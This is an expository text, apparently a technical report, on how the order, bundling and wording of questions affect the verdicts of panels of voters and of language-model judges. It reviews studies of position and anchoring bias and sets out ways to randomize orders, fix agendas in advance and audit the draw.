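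If the ministers also vote on the spending limit, the chance of overruling a unanimous judgment rises to 2/5. The agenda then has five propositions that conflict, and the ministers are unanimous on two of them, the limit and the refusal to raise taxes. In half of the cases where a unanimous judgment is overruled, the government rejects the limit, a fact about its own budget that every minister accepts.

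This danger arises only when at least four propositions clash. *Unanimity Overruled* (Nehring, Pivato and Puppe, 2013) explains that when only three clash, it takes two earlier majority decisions to force the third. Any two majorities share at least one member, who must accept what the two decisions imply, so the panel cannot be unanimous against it. Three majorities may have no member in common, so their decisions can force a result that every member rejects. The danger therefore cannot arise in the code example, but it can with a checklist of three or more criteria.

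A panel can remove the danger by collecting all votes first, accepting every unanimous judgment, and randomizing the order of the rest. Unanimous judgments cannot contradict each other, since every member holds all of them. The members' votes, not the setter, determine which propositions go first.

### Splitting and bundling change the odds

Suppose approval requires *k* conditions, and a majority of the panel accepts each condition but a majority rejects approval itself. The panel approves only if it votes on approval after all the conditions. If it votes on approval earlier, at least one condition is still undecided, so the previous decisions don't force approval and the majority against it prevails. In a random order, each of the *k* + 1 propositions is equally likely to come last, so the probability of approval is 1/(*k* + 1), which is one third with two conditions and one eleventh with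 ten.

The setter can therefore change the probability by changing the number of conditions. For example, a panel might have five members and three conditions, P1, P2 and P3. Members 1, 2 and 3 accept P1 and P2, and members 3, 4 and 5 accept P3. Each condition has three votes, but only member 3 accepts all of them.

| Conditions on the agenda | Chance of approval |
|---|---|
| P1, P2 and P3 separately | 1/4 |
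| "P1 and P2" as one item, P3 | 1/3 |
| P1, "P2 and P3" as one item | 0 |
| P1 split into two items, P2, P3 | 1/5 |

Bundling P1 with P2 raises the chance of approval from 1/4 to 1/3, because the same three members accept both, so the combined item still passes and there is one fewer condition. Bundling P2 with P3 reduces the chance to zero. Only member 3 accepts both, so the majority rejects the combined item and approval in every order. The last row assumes that everyone who accepts P1 accepts both of its parts. A setter who wants a rejection could also add trivial conditions that all members accept, since each one further lowers the chance of approval. Taking unanimous judgments first would prevent this, because the trivial conditions would no longer be part of the draw.

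A random order does not protect against a setter who removes the conclusion, as the central bank's chair did. The majority verdicts on the remaining propositions do not conflict, so every order produces the result the setter wants.

### Misreporting under a random order

List points out that fixing the order does not stop members from voting falsely on early propositions to change later results. Suppose a government decides on taxes, education, health and defence in that order, and one minister cares most about defence. If this minister votes against the health increase despite supporting it, the increase fails and the money goes to defence.

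A random order makes this lie less attractive if the government collects all votes before the draw. Honest voting already gives defence a 3/4 chance. The lie makes defence certain and rules out a tax rise, but it also cuts the chance of more health spending from 3/4 to zero and guarantees the education increase that minister 3 opposes. With the fixed order, the lie benefits the minister if defence matters more to them than health. With the random order, defence has to matter more than three times as much as health, assuming that taxes and education matter equally.

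This calculation assumes that only one panel member lies. *Strategic Sequential Voting in Multi-Issue Domains* studies voters who all vote strategically on a series of yes-or-no issues. They can reach an outcome that every voter ranks near the bottom, and changing the order of the issues cannot completely prevent this.

### Rules for a fair draw

A setter who controls the draw can still choose the verdict, so how the draw is run matters as much as its randomness. A program usually generates a random order from a number called a seed, and the same seed always produces the same order.

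The team has to close the agenda before anyone knows the seed. Otherwise the setter can look at the order and adapt the questions. In the five-member example, if the question of approval comes last, a setter who wants a rejection can get one just by bundling P2 with P3. The members should also submit their answers before anyone knows the seed, so that none can tailor a false vote to the order.

Nobody may redraw the seed, because repeated draws would let a developer who wants the code change approved raise the chance of approval from one in three with one draw to about 70 percent with three and 98 percent with ten. Redraws can look innocent, for example when someone restarts a run after a technical fault or submits the same change again with a new comment. The team therefore needs a rule that a case's first draw also applies to restarts and to resubmissions that change nothing of substance.

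Computing the seed from the text of the agenda would make the draw reproducible, but the setter could then try small changes in wording until one produced a convenient order. A safer seed is a number that nobody can know when the agenda closes, such as the result of a public lottery later that day.

Finally, the team should log the draw so that an auditor can recompute the verdict. The log should contain the closed agenda, the members' answers, the seed, the program that turns the seed into an order, and the time of each step. It should also include abandoned runs, because otherwise the auditor could not tell whether someone had discarded other runs before the final one.

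### Computing every order instead

If the members answer each question without seeing earlier questions or results, their answers do not depend on the order. The panel can then collect the answers once and calculate the result of every order without calling the models again. For the code change, it would report that two of the six orders lead to approval. No one has to trust a random draw, and by List's theorem, if the result varies with the order, the majority verdicts contradict each other. If a model sees the questions in sequence, its answers may change with the order, so the panel would have to call the models again for each order.

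Ten criteria and a conclusion can be put in almost 40 million orders, but a computer can estimate the share of orders that produce each verdict to within about one percentage point from a random sample of 10,000. Finding out which outcomes are possible at all requires examining even fewer cases. Baumeister, Boes and Weishaupt (2021), in *Complexity of Sequential Rules in Judgment Aggregation*, show that moving the initial verdicts that are kept to the front of an order does not change its result. A program can therefore search through sets of compatible verdicts instead of orders, and there are at most 2,048 such sets here.

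Finding an order of questions that leads to a particular verdict can be very hard when the agenda contains complicated logical formulas. Baumeister and colleagues prove that deciding whether such an order exists belongs to a class of problems thought to be harder than NP-complete ones, even for a panel of two. Ordinary checklists do not have this difficulty, because the only logical connection between their items is that approval requires all of them.

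The share of orders is not a measure of how many members support a verdict. Nehring and colleagues use an example with four options, which here can be four answers, W, X, Y and Z, that three models rank. Model 1 ranks them W, X, Y, Z, model 2 ranks them X, Y, Z, W, and model 3 ranks them Y, Z, W, X. The panel votes on the six pairs in sequence, which allows 720 orders. Counting them all gives these shares:

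| Final ranking | Share of orders (percent) | Supported by |
|---|---|---|
| X, Y, Z, W | 48.3 | model 2 |
| W, X, Y, Z | 16.1 | model 1 |
| Y, Z, W, X | 16.1 | model 3 |
| Y, W, X, Z | 13.3 | nobody |
| Z, W, X, Y | 6.1 | nobody |

Each model's ranking has one supporter, but model 2's gets three times the share of the others because it reverses only one majority result, that W beats X. That result is part of every contradiction among the pairs. The last ranking puts Z above Y, although all three models prefer Y to Z.

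For rankings, a program can partly randomize the order of questions and still respect unanimity. It draws a random sequence of answers, and the panel compares the first answer with all the others, the second with all that remain, and so on. Nehring and colleagues prove that every order of this kind preserves unanimous preferences. They also prove that no fixed order does the same for a checklist with three or more conditions.

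The setter can also influence a published share. In the five-member example, bundling P1 with P2 raises the share of orders that end in approval from a quarter to a third, so the report has to include the list of questions. If the team approves whatever passes in at least 30 percent of orders, the bundling changes the verdict from rejection to approval.

### Drawing the proposer at random

Another way to weaken the agenda setter is to randomize who makes the proposals. *Voting with Random Proposers* (Gersbach and Valkanova, 2025) analyses a procedure with a fixed number of rounds. In each round, a randomly chosen member proposes an option, and everyone votes between it and the winner of the previous round. The winner of the last round takes effect.

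Suppose a large panel has to choose a pass mark between 0 and 100, and the members' favourite marks are spread evenly over that range. With two rounds left, the draw picks a member whose favourite is 20. If this member proposes 20 and wins, the next proposer can get any mark from 20 to 80 accepted, because a majority likes 80 at least as much as 20. If the member proposes 50 instead, no later proposal can beat it. Gersbach and Valkanova measure a member's dissatisfaction by the squared distance between the result and the member's favourite. This member's dissatisfaction is 900 if the result is 50, but averages 1,440 after a proposal of 20. So even a member far from the middle does best by proposing the middle.

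The middle option here is the Condorcet winner, the option that beats every other in a direct vote. Gersbach and Valkanova prove that voting honestly is a weakly dominant strategy, meaning that a member can never do better by voting another way. Two rounds are enough to reach the Condorcet winner if the members' favourites are distributed fairly symmetrically or the starting point is not extreme. In very lopsided panels, members at the far end may propose their own favourite. But at most half the members can do this, so the chance that the first five proposers all do is at most 1/32. Six rounds therefore reach the Condorcet winner with a probability of at least 96.8 percent.

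The result relies on strong assumptions. The options lie on a single line, and each member has one favourite and likes other options less the further they are from it, equally in both directions. All members know how the favourites are distributed and how many rounds there will be, and they care only about the final result. The proof also assumes an infinitely large panel and a technical condition on the distribution. If members don't know the distribution, Gersbach and Valkanova expect them to guess where the middle is, which may take more rounds. If the options don't lie on a line, there may be no Condorcet winner.

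The code example fails the first assumption because its three members cannot be ordered along a line. The assumption is reasonable for a pass mark, but a panel of models hardly needs the procedure there. Gersbach and Valkanova designed it for groups without a central authority that could collect everyone's favourite. A program that runs a panel can ask each model for its preferred mark and take the median, which gives the same result in one step. Random proposers are more useful when the models must generate the options, as long as no one person controls several models' prompts.

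### Different verdicts for identical cases

The main drawback of a random order is that two identical cases can get different verdicts. Suppose two developers submit changes on which the three models vote as in the code example, and the panel draws a separate order for each. The chance that it approves one change and rejects the other is 4/9. The findings differ with probability 2/3, so one developer may have to write more tests while the other has to look for a security flaw.

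Randomizing the order of questions has an effect only when the majority verdicts contradict each other. For the independent members with a competence of 0.7 considered earlier, this happens in about one case in fifteen with three members and one in eight with eleven.

With two premises, the sequential rule gives the same verdict on approval as the premise-based rule when C comes last, and the same as the conclusion-based rule otherwise. In a random order C comes last one time in three, so the sequential rule's accuracy is one third of the premise-based rule's plus two thirds of the conclusion-based rule's. With eleven independent members, this gives 88.2 percent, compared with 92.5 percent for the premise-based rule and 86.1 percent for the conclusion-based rule. About three quarters of the disputed changes in this panel deserve approval, but the sequential rule rejects two thirds of the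 disputed changes, because the odds depend on the number of questions and not on the evidence. With three members, or with eleven that share errors, the three rules are within about a percentage point of one another, and the random order reduces accuracy very little.

A random order also ignores any good reason for a particular order. Peleg and Zamir argue that every such problem has a natural order. For example, a court would ask whether a contract is valid before asking whether the defendant is liable.

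A team can reduce the inequality by drawing one order for a whole batch of cases that use the same agenda. Identical cases in the batch then get identical verdicts, and the expected accuracy stays the same. But a single draw decides every disputed case in the batch, so the setter has much more to gain from tampering with it.

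## What happens when question order is randomized for language models?

The lottery over sequential verdicts relied on each member giving the same answers in every order, but a language model's answers often change with the order when it answers several questions in one conversation. Shuffling the questions and averaging over three to five orders removes most of the effect of position. But the answers still depend on one another, and the averages can mislead a team that compares two groups of items. Asking each question in a separate conversation keeps one answer from influencing the next, often at a similar cost.

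### Why the answers change

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on the prompt and everything the model has written so far. If one prompt asks about test coverage (P), security (Q) and approval (C), the answer on Q depends partly on the answer the model has just written on P. Position also matters by itself, because some models favour the first item in a list and others the last.

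An agenda setter can exploit both effects without changing any proposition, by trying several orders in private and putting a criterion wherever the panel judges it most leniently. No aggregation rule protects against this, because the order changes the answers themselves, rather than how the panel combines fixed answers, as it does under a sequential rule.

*Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany et al., 2026) measured how an earlier score in the context affects the next one. Eight models scored 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, with a pass mark of 4. In one condition, the prompt described the text as a revision and gave a previous score, drawn at random from below the pass mark. Seven of the eight models then gave lower scores. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's average fell by 0.71 points, and the share of texts it passed fell by 22 percentage points. The effect was weakest for code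 review. In a follow-up on one model and task, neither step-by-step reasoning nor a warning to disregard the earlier score reduced the effect.

The previous score concerned the same text, so the experiment resembles a second round of voting more than a list of different questions. *Presentation Sensitivity in Typed Decision Models for Subjective Text Evaluation* (2026) found similar influence in decision models, which return only probabilities for a fixed set of answers. Feedback from a previous judge raised their scores in every configuration. The effect of position varied by model. One favoured the second option in all three tasks, another had almost no preference, and a third favoured different positions in different tasks. The same formula therefore cannot correct position bias in every member of a panel.

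### How often a swap changes the verdict

Zhao and colleagues tested for order effects by swapping the two answers that a judge compares. Feng, Wang and colleagues ran this test on 13 models in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), using 650 questions with six answers each. In the easy set, six models of very different ability wrote the answers. In the hard set, a single model wrote all six, so they were much closer in quality.

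| Judge | Inconsistent pairs, easy set (percent) | Inconsistent pairs, hard set (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.2 | 25.0 |
| GPT-5 Chat | 14.3 | 43.6 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 27.9 | 46.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.1 | 57.3 |
| People | 14.5 | 33.2 |

The figures include cases where a tie became a preference. The human figures also include ordinary disagreement, because different people saw the two orders. In a separate sample of 1,120 pairs, the rate ranged from 25.3 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to 76.2 percent for Llama 3 8B. Order matters most when the answers are close in quality, which is also when an agenda setter can most easily change the winner.

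Combining judges helped only a little. A panel of three strong models was inconsistent on 24.5 percent of the hard pairs, compared with 25.0 percent for its best member. A debate between copies of one model increased inconsistency in three of four comparisons. Inconsistency fell by 16 percent when a judge wrote one rubric per question and used it for every pair of answers.

Order does not cause all of these reversals, because a model can answer the same prompt differently on two runs. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) asked two OpenAI models to compare 29 pairs of answers 50 times each, and matched each kind of variation to a remedy.

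| Source of variation | What Yagubyan found | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | 13.6 percent of verdicts differed from the same judge's most common verdict | Repeat the question and take a majority |
| Position | One judge preferred the first answer on 21 of 29 pairs | Randomize the position |
| Wording | An equivalent prompt changed the majority verdict in 5 of 20 cases | Test several wordings |
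| Choice of judge | The two judges disagreed on 7 of 29 pairs | Use several judges |

The sources are hard to separate. Yagubyan randomized the order of the answers across trials, so the 13.6 percent includes some effect of position. The judge that seemed to favour the first answer may also have preferred text from its own model. On average, the majority verdict from 11 trials had a 95 percent chance of matching the verdict from 50, but the least stable pairs needed more than 50 trials. Setting the temperature, which controls output randomness, to zero cut the rate of differing verdicts to 2.8 percent for one judge and 7.9 percent for the other.

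Shuffling deals only with position. A setter who controls the wording can still use it to change verdicts, however often the panel reshuffles.

### Fixed, random and balanced orders

Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, compared several ways of ordering a rubric. They tested six open-weight judges, which anyone can download: two sizes each of GPT-OSS, Qwen3.5 and Gemma 3. The judges rated chatbot answers, stories and summaries from four datasets. For each item, a judge chose a score from 1 to 5 from a list that described what each score means. It read every item ten times under each of three methods:

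- Fixed: the list runs from 1 to 5 every time.
- Random: the list has ten randomly drawn orders.
- Balanced: the list has five rotations of 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and five rotations of the reverse, so each score appears exactly twice in each position.

Under the balanced method, a judge without position bias would choose each position 20 percent of the time. On the summaries, Gemma 3 27B chose the last position 31.4 percent of the time and the first 11.5 percent. GPT-OSS-20B had the opposite bias, choosing the first position 27.8 percent of the time and the last 16.8 percent. GPT-OSS-120B chose the first and last positions close to 20 percent of the time each.

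Random orders did about as well as balanced ones. Two of the datasets had human ratings, which gave 12 comparisons across the six judges. The correlation with human ratings never differed by more than 0.015 between the two methods, and in ten comparisons the difference was not statistically significant. The balanced method had a significantly higher correlation than the fixed order in eight comparisons, by up to 0.083, and never a significantly lower one. The gains came mainly from strongly biased judges. Judges make many other kinds of error, so removing position bias does not always bring their ratings closer to human ratings.

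Where shuffling helped, three different orders gave about two thirds of the improvement that ten gave, and five gave about 85 percent. Reading the questions in the same order ten times gave only 8 percent, because at temperature zero the judges mostly gave the same answers each time.

An earlier paper, *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Dou and colleagues, 2025), advises against fully random rubrics, arguing that they make a prompt less coherent and tend to reduce accuracy. On one test, random order lowered Qwen3-8B's correlation with human scores from 0.51 to 0.48, though it raised GPT-4o's from 0.57 to 0.59. But the paper compared single readings, whereas Xu and colleagues averaged ten. A single random order only replaces a familiar arrangement with an odd one, while averaging over several can cancel their separate effects. A panel that shuffles once per case therefore makes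 the order unpredictable but gets little of the benefit of averaging.

Order also affected which answer won. On three datasets with four candidate answers per prompt, Xu and colleagues found that the balanced method and the fixed order produced different winners on 15 to 41 percent of prompts, depending on the judge and dataset. Even for GPT-OSS-120B, the least biased judge, the winner changed on 21 to 38 percent. Some of these changes probably only broke ties, since a judge that gives an answer the same score every time produces whole-number scores under a fixed order, and these tie more easily than averages over ten orders, which are often fractions.

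An agenda setter would find the order of the criteria more useful to manipulate. Xu and colleagues tested it separately by having the judges score six criteria for each story, or four for each summary, in one prompt. The position of a criterion significantly affected its score in 58 of 60 tests. Qwen3.5-9B's engagement scores for stories were 0.52 points above their average when that criterion came first and 0.25 points below it when the criterion came fourth. The largest gap between a criterion's best and worst positions was 0.80 points on the five-point scale. Balancing the order of the criteria improved agreement with people in six of 12 comparisons, and random orders again did almost as well.

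Changing the prompt was less effective. Telling judges to ignore the order of the scores had almost no effect on position bias, and asking for step-by-step reasoning reduced it by 8 percent. Including two worked examples, one from each end of the scale, reduced it by about a third. Five of the six judges had a stronger position bias with two options than with three, so a panel cannot avoid the problem by using yes-or-no answers.

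### How one rating affects the next

In *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges*, Li and Ding (2026) studied judges that rate a long list of items in one context. Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 each accepted or rejected the same 30 research proposals in 200 batches. Each batch contained all 30 proposals in a new random order, so each judge gave 6,000 ratings.

Gemini accepted 73.0 percent of proposals that followed a rejection and 66.6 percent of those that followed an acceptance. Part of this gap arises because each proposal appears once per batch, so the proposals left after an acceptance are slightly weaker on average. With 30 proposals, this could explain at most about 3.4 percentage points (1/29) of the 6.4-point gap.

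To separate quality from context, Li and Ding fitted a statistical model in which the probability of acceptance is

σ(*θ* + *C*), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*x*)).

Here *θ* is the proposal's quality by the judge's own standard, and σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. *C* is the shift caused by the proposal's context. It combines the effects of recent ratings and of being first in the batch with the judge's overall strictness in that batch.

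Accepting one proposal made all three judges less likely to accept the next, even after allowing for each proposal's quality. For Gemini, an acceptance lowered *C* by 0.53, enough to reduce a 50 percent chance of accepting the next proposal to 37 percent. Ratings up to three proposals earlier also affected the ratings of GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku. Li and Ding then collected 100 new batches and checked how often one rating followed another. The fitted models' 95 percent prediction intervals contained 34 of the 36 observed frequencies.

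### Why shuffling can find the best item

The usual procedure is to shuffle the items many times and rank them by how often the judge accepts them. Li and Ding prove that this procedure finds the best item if it is far enough ahead of the next best.

1. In a random order, every item is equally likely to appear in each position and to follow any other item.
2. Over many batches, all items therefore face almost the same mix of context shifts. A small difference remains because an item cannot follow itself, but it shrinks as the list grows.
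3. For any given shift, a better item has a higher chance of acceptance. If all items face the same mix of shifts, the better item also has the higher average.

Each rating still influences the next one when the order is shuffled, but shuffling spreads this influence almost equally over the items, so their ranking stays the same.

### Why it can fail to compare two groups

A team may also want to know which of two groups of items is better on average, such as the code changes written by two AI models. Comparing the groups' average acceptance rates can give the wrong answer because the curve σ is not a straight line.

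Suppose each group has two items and the context shift is zero.

| | Quality of the two items | Average quality | Chance of acceptance (percent) | Average acceptance (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 1 and 1 | 1 | 73 and 73 | 73 |
| Group B | −1 and 3 | 1 | 27 and 95 | 61 |

The groups have the same average quality, but the judge's acceptance rate is 12 percentage points higher for group A. The acceptance curve flattens near 100 percent, so group B's excellent item raises the group's rate less than its poor item lowers it. Among weak items, the bias favors group B. If both of group A's items have quality −1 and group B's have −3 and 1, the judge accepts 27 percent of group A and 39 percent of group B.

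More batches do not help. They bring the measured rates closer to 73 and 61 percent, so the gap remains while the random error shrinks, and a statistical test becomes more likely to report a difference between the groups. Li and Ding simulated two groups of 15 items with the same average quality but different spreads. The test should have reported a difference in 5 percent of runs, but it did so in 18.1 percent with 30 batches and 54.9 percent with 150.

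The figures of 73 and 61 percent are right if the team wants to know what share of each group's items the judge would accept, and mislead only as a measure of average quality. Shuffling does not cause the problem, since the same curve would apply if the judge rated every item in a separate context. A setter who chooses the items can exploit the curve by giving one group a mixture of strong and weak items and the other group items of similar quality.

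### Balanced sequences and the fitted model

A Williams design replaces random orders with a carefully balanced set. For four items, it consists of these four batches:

| Batch | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | D | C |
| 2 | B | C | A | D |
| 3 | C | D | B | A |
| 4 | D | A | C | B |

The design puts each item in every position once and directly after every other item exactly once. Li and Ding's version assigns items to the design's letters at random. The design equalizes the contexts within a few batches, whereas random orders equalize them only in the long run.

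The benefit of the Williams design, which balances the order of items, depends on how strongly position affects the judge. In a simulation based on Claude Haiku, with six equally good items, the judge accepted the first item 91 percent of the time and the second 42 percent. When one of the six items was better than the rest, the design raised the chance of finding it from 48.1 to 51.2 percent with 18 batches. In a simulation based on Gemini, where position had little effect, the design made no detectable difference. It also does not remove the bias in group comparisons, because balancing the order does not change how acceptance varies with position.

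The fitted model removes this bias if its form is roughly right. It estimates the quality *θ* of every item from the recorded orders and ratings, then compares the groups' average qualities, with no extra calls to the judge. In the same simulation of equal groups, a standard test based on the fitted model falsely reported a difference 3.8 to 5.5 percent of the time. But the method needs plenty of data. When Li and Ding simulated a judge with a longer memory than the model assumed, the error rate was 24.5 percent with 30 batches and fell to about 6 percent with 90 or more.

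Both methods were also tried on real data. The three judges assessed 30 pairs of statistical terms, half found by a new method of analysis and half by an older one. Human assessors had favoured the new method of analysis.

| Judge | Comparing average acceptance | Comparing fitted quality |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | New method better | New method better |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | No clear difference | New method better |
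| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Older method better | No clear difference |

The fitted model agreed with the human assessment more often and never contradicted it. But that assessment is not an independent standard, because it comes from the 2020 paper in which Li and others introduced the new method.

### A separate context for each question

Asking each question in a new conversation prevents earlier answers from influencing later ones, whereas randomizing the order averages out that influence. The model sees the code change and one question, but none of its other answers. Rearranging the questions then gives no advantage, so the panel does not need to randomize their order.

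Separate contexts should also reduce halo effects between criteria. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) measured these effects in essay scoring by the residual correlation between a judge's scores for different traits. The correlation averaged 0.26 across 12 models and ranged from 0.15 to 0.49. On two sets of essays where people and models scored the same traits, no model had a stronger halo effect than the more affected of the two human raters.

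It is less clear how much separate contexts improve accuracy. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* tested its language-model judges with questions in separate contexts and with questions together in one context, and its main conclusions about accuracy, shared errors and cost were the same. Separate contexts also don't remove biases within a question, such as those caused by its wording or the order of "yes" and "no".

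The drawback of asking each question in a separate context is that a model's answers may be inconsistent. When a model answers P, Q and C together, it can check that its answer on C follows from the other two. In separate contexts, it may accept P and Q but reject C, so even one member's answers can contradict the approval policy. Most of the theory of judgment aggregation assumes that each member's answers are consistent.

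Averaging over shuffled orders carries the same risk. Suppose one model reviews the code change three times, with the questions in a different order each time, and gives the three sets of answers that the three models gave in the original example. Taking its most common answer to each question then produces the same contradiction. A team can avoid this by combining each member's readings with a rule that always gives consistent results, such as the premise-based or distance-based rule.

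### When members discuss the case

Panel members can't have separate contexts if they have to read one another's arguments. Each message in a discussion becomes part of the next speaker's context, so a small early difference can affect everything that follows.

*Low-Margin Branch Points in Deterministic LLM Deliberation* (Shimao and Khern-am-nuai, 2026) studied five copies of a small Qwen model that discussed three health-financing policies for 20 rounds. The copies always chose the most probable next token, so an undisturbed rerun reproduced the discussion exactly. The researchers then slightly altered the model's internal state at selected tokens. The text changed within the next ten tokens in 11.8 percent of trials where the two most probable tokens had been nearly tied, but in none of the 2,560 trials where one token was clearly the most probable.

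The researchers let 15 of the altered discussions continue to the end. The text remained different in all 15, and three ended in a different decision. These cases do not show how often a real discussion would change course, since the researchers selected them and created the disturbances artificially. But they do show that an exact rerun proves little about stability, because an auditor can reproduce a logged verdict perfectly even if it depended on a choice between two almost equally likely words.

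### Counting the model calls

The amount of computation shuffling requires depends on how the panel asks its questions. Suppose the panel has *m* members, *q* questions and *K* orders. The last column uses three members, ten questions and three orders.

| Method | Model calls | Example |
|---|---|---|
| All questions in one prompt, *K* orders | *m* × *K* | 9 |
| One question per turn in a shared conversation, *K* orders | *m* × *q* × *K* | 90 |
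| A separate context for each question | *m* × *q* | 30 |
| Separate contexts, with "yes" first and then "no" first | 2 × *m* × *q* | 60 |

If all questions fit in one prompt, shuffling them takes fewer calls than asking each in a separate context whenever there are fewer orders than questions. For the code change, with three questions, three orders and three panel members, both methods take nine calls. Balancing ten criteria as Xu and colleagues did takes 20 orders, or 60 calls for three members. Trying every order of ten questions with the same panel would take almost 11 million calls.

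Providers usually charge by the token, so the number of calls is a poor guide to the price. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* notes that separate requests multiply the number of calls by the number of criteria but raise the cost far less. Suppose a code change takes 2,000 tokens, each question 50, and each answer with its reasoning 500. One member then uses 7,500 tokens to answer ten questions in one prompt, 22,500 to answer them in three different orders, and 25,500 to answer them in separate contexts. If output tokens cost five times as much as input tokens, separate contexts cost a little over half as much as three orders, because the model writes each answer once instead of three times.

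The comparison changes if questions are repeated to account for chance variation. Shuffled readings also serve as repeated trials, whereas asking each question in a separate context requires additional runs. Eleven runs of each question would take 330 calls in the example. Discussions take even more calls. If five members each speak once in each of 20 rounds, one discussion takes 100 calls, and testing ten speaking orders takes 1,000.

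## Does it help if a separate party fixes the agenda in advance?

Fixing the agenda in advance stops a setter from choosing each question based on earlier answers. It helps much less if the setter can predict the answers, as anyone with access to the same models can. The protection is strongest when someone with no stake in the verdict writes the agenda before the case exists, but an agenda written that early may leave out a question that matters to the case.

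### Commitment and separation

Having a separate party fix the agenda in advance combines two safeguards: commitment, which means that nobody changes the agenda after seeing any of the members' judgments, and separation, which means that whoever writes the agenda has no stake in the verdict.

Fixing the agenda in advance and having a separate party set it are different safeguards, and a panel can have one without the other. A developer who wants a code change merged can commit to a checklist before the review and still pick one that favours merging. A neutral coordinator has no stake in the outcome, but if it chooses questions as the answers come in, it can steer the panel toward whatever it already believes.

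Commitment has to cover more than the list of questions. In the code example, majorities accept test coverage (P) and security (Q) but reject approval (C), and every item left open gives the setter some influence:

| Left open | What the setter can still do |
|---|---|
| Propositions | Delete C and let a script derive approval from P and Q |
| Wording and defaults | Under the veto rule, ask about "a flaw" instead of "no flaw" and reverse the finding |
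| Choice of premises | Make P and C the premises, and so "find" a flaw that two of the three models do not see |
| Order | Under a sequential rule, put C last to get an approval |
| Aggregation rule | Use the premise-based rule for an approval, the conclusion-based rule for a rejection |
| Membership | Replace model 3 with a second copy of model 1, which gives approval a majority |
| Stopping point | Prolong or repeat the discussion until the majority is favourable |

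### A setter that reacts to each vote

*Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) analyses a setter that commits to nothing in advance. The voting procedure is the same as with random proposers, except that one setter makes every proposal. The first vote is between the setter's first proposal and an option already in force. The setter sees each vote before making its next proposal, and the members anticipate where each vote will lead.

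Their main example has four options, with *z* in force at the start. These rankings produce the majorities they describe:

| | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| Setter | *w, x, y, z* |
| Member 1 | *z, w, x, y* |
| Member 2 | *x, y, z, w* |
| Member 3 | *y, z, w, x* |

With three rounds, the setter can propose *y*, then *x*, then *w*. Members 1 and 3 vote for all three proposals and the setter gets *w*, although every member prefers *z* to *w*.

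Working backwards shows why. In the last round *x* is in force, and members 1 and 3 prefer *w* to it. In the second round *y* is in force. If the members accept *x*, the last round leads to *w*. If they refuse, the setter will propose *x* again in the last round and it will pass. They are therefore choosing between *w* and *x*, so members 1 and 3 accept *x* to get *w*. The first vote is also a choice between *w* and *x*, because if the members refuse *y*, the setter still has two rounds to move the committee from *z* to *y* and then to *x*.

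Ali and colleagues call a problem manipulable if, for every option except the setter's favourite, there is another that both the setter and a majority prefer. They prove that, given enough rounds, the setter can get its favourite from every starting point if and only if the problem is manipulable. If the list of options is finite and nobody ranks two options equally, the setter needs at most one round fewer than the number of options.

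A single numerical choice usually doesn't meet this condition. In the earlier pass-mark example, the median member wants 50, so a setter who wants 90 can raise a mark of 20 to about 80, but no further. When a panel decides three or more numerical issues together, the condition almost always holds, so a setter can gain by adding an issue to the package, even one already settled the way it wants.

Earlier models assumed that the setter commits to a sequence of proposals before the first vote. In the example, commitment limits the setter when members look ahead, but not when they treat each vote in isolation:

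| Setter's proposals | Members | Best result for the setter |
|---|---|---|
| Free, one round | Look ahead | *y* |
| Free, two rounds | Look ahead | *x* |
| Free, three or more rounds | Look ahead | *w* |
| Free, no final round | Look ahead | *y* |
| Fixed sequence | Look ahead | *x* |
| Fixed sequence | Treat each vote in isolation | *w* |

The fourth row shows why the stopping point should be among the things fixed in advance, and why a setter with a stake in the outcome should not choose it. If the last round is known, the setter can use it to make an offer that it cannot later amend. Otherwise, members reject proposals that they expect the setter to build on.

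Commitment can even help an interested setter. Ali and colleagues change the majorities so that *x* beats both *w* and *z*, while *w* beats *y*. A free setter now gets only *x*, because the members know that it would propose *x* at the end if *z* were still in force. If the setter can bind itself to propose *w* and then *y*, the members must choose between those two, and they accept *w*. Someone with a stake who writes a frozen agenda can thus use it to make a threat that they would not otherwise carry out.

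A unanimity requirement removes the setter's guarantee. In the first example, *z* would stay in force because it is member 1's favourite, but whoever chose *z* as the starting point would then have decided the outcome.

These results concern rival options, such as four versions of a plan, not yes-or-no judgments on connected propositions. They also assume the setter knows how members will vote. The last row of the table probably describes AI panels best, because developers usually ask each model for its judgment on the current question. In that case, a setter who knows the majorities can work out the whole sequence beforehand and so loses nothing by committing to it.

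Freezing the agenda just before the members answer is too late if the setter has already tested the case on copies of the models. The team has to freeze it before the case arrives, for instance by fixing one checklist for every code change submitted next month. The setter can still test checklists on old changes and choose a lenient one, but it cannot tailor the checklist to a change that nobody has written yet.

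### When the setter controls only the order

A setter has much less power if the proposals are unrelated and it controls only their order. *Agenda control as a cheap talk game* (Casella, 2011) studies a committee whose members have one vote on each proposal and one bonus vote to add wherever they like. The chair announces the order at the start. The order can matter only because of the bonus votes. It can signal which proposal the chair cares about most, and the other members then tend to use their bonus votes on other proposals.

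Casella measures efficiency as the share of the possible improvement over random decisions that the committee achieves. For three members and three proposals, efficiency is 92.3 percent when a computer sets the order. When the chair sets it, the predicted figure is between 91.7 and 92.3 percent, depending on how much the order reveals. The chair's expected payoff is at most about 2 percent higher than another member's. With four members, letting the chair set the order does not reduce efficiency.

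In a laboratory experiment with 112 students, payoffs were very close to these predictions, and being chair changed a student's payoff by less than 1 percent. If every student had instead spent the bonus vote on the proposal that mattered least to them, efficiency would have been 12 percent lower in groups of three and 20 percent lower in groups of four.

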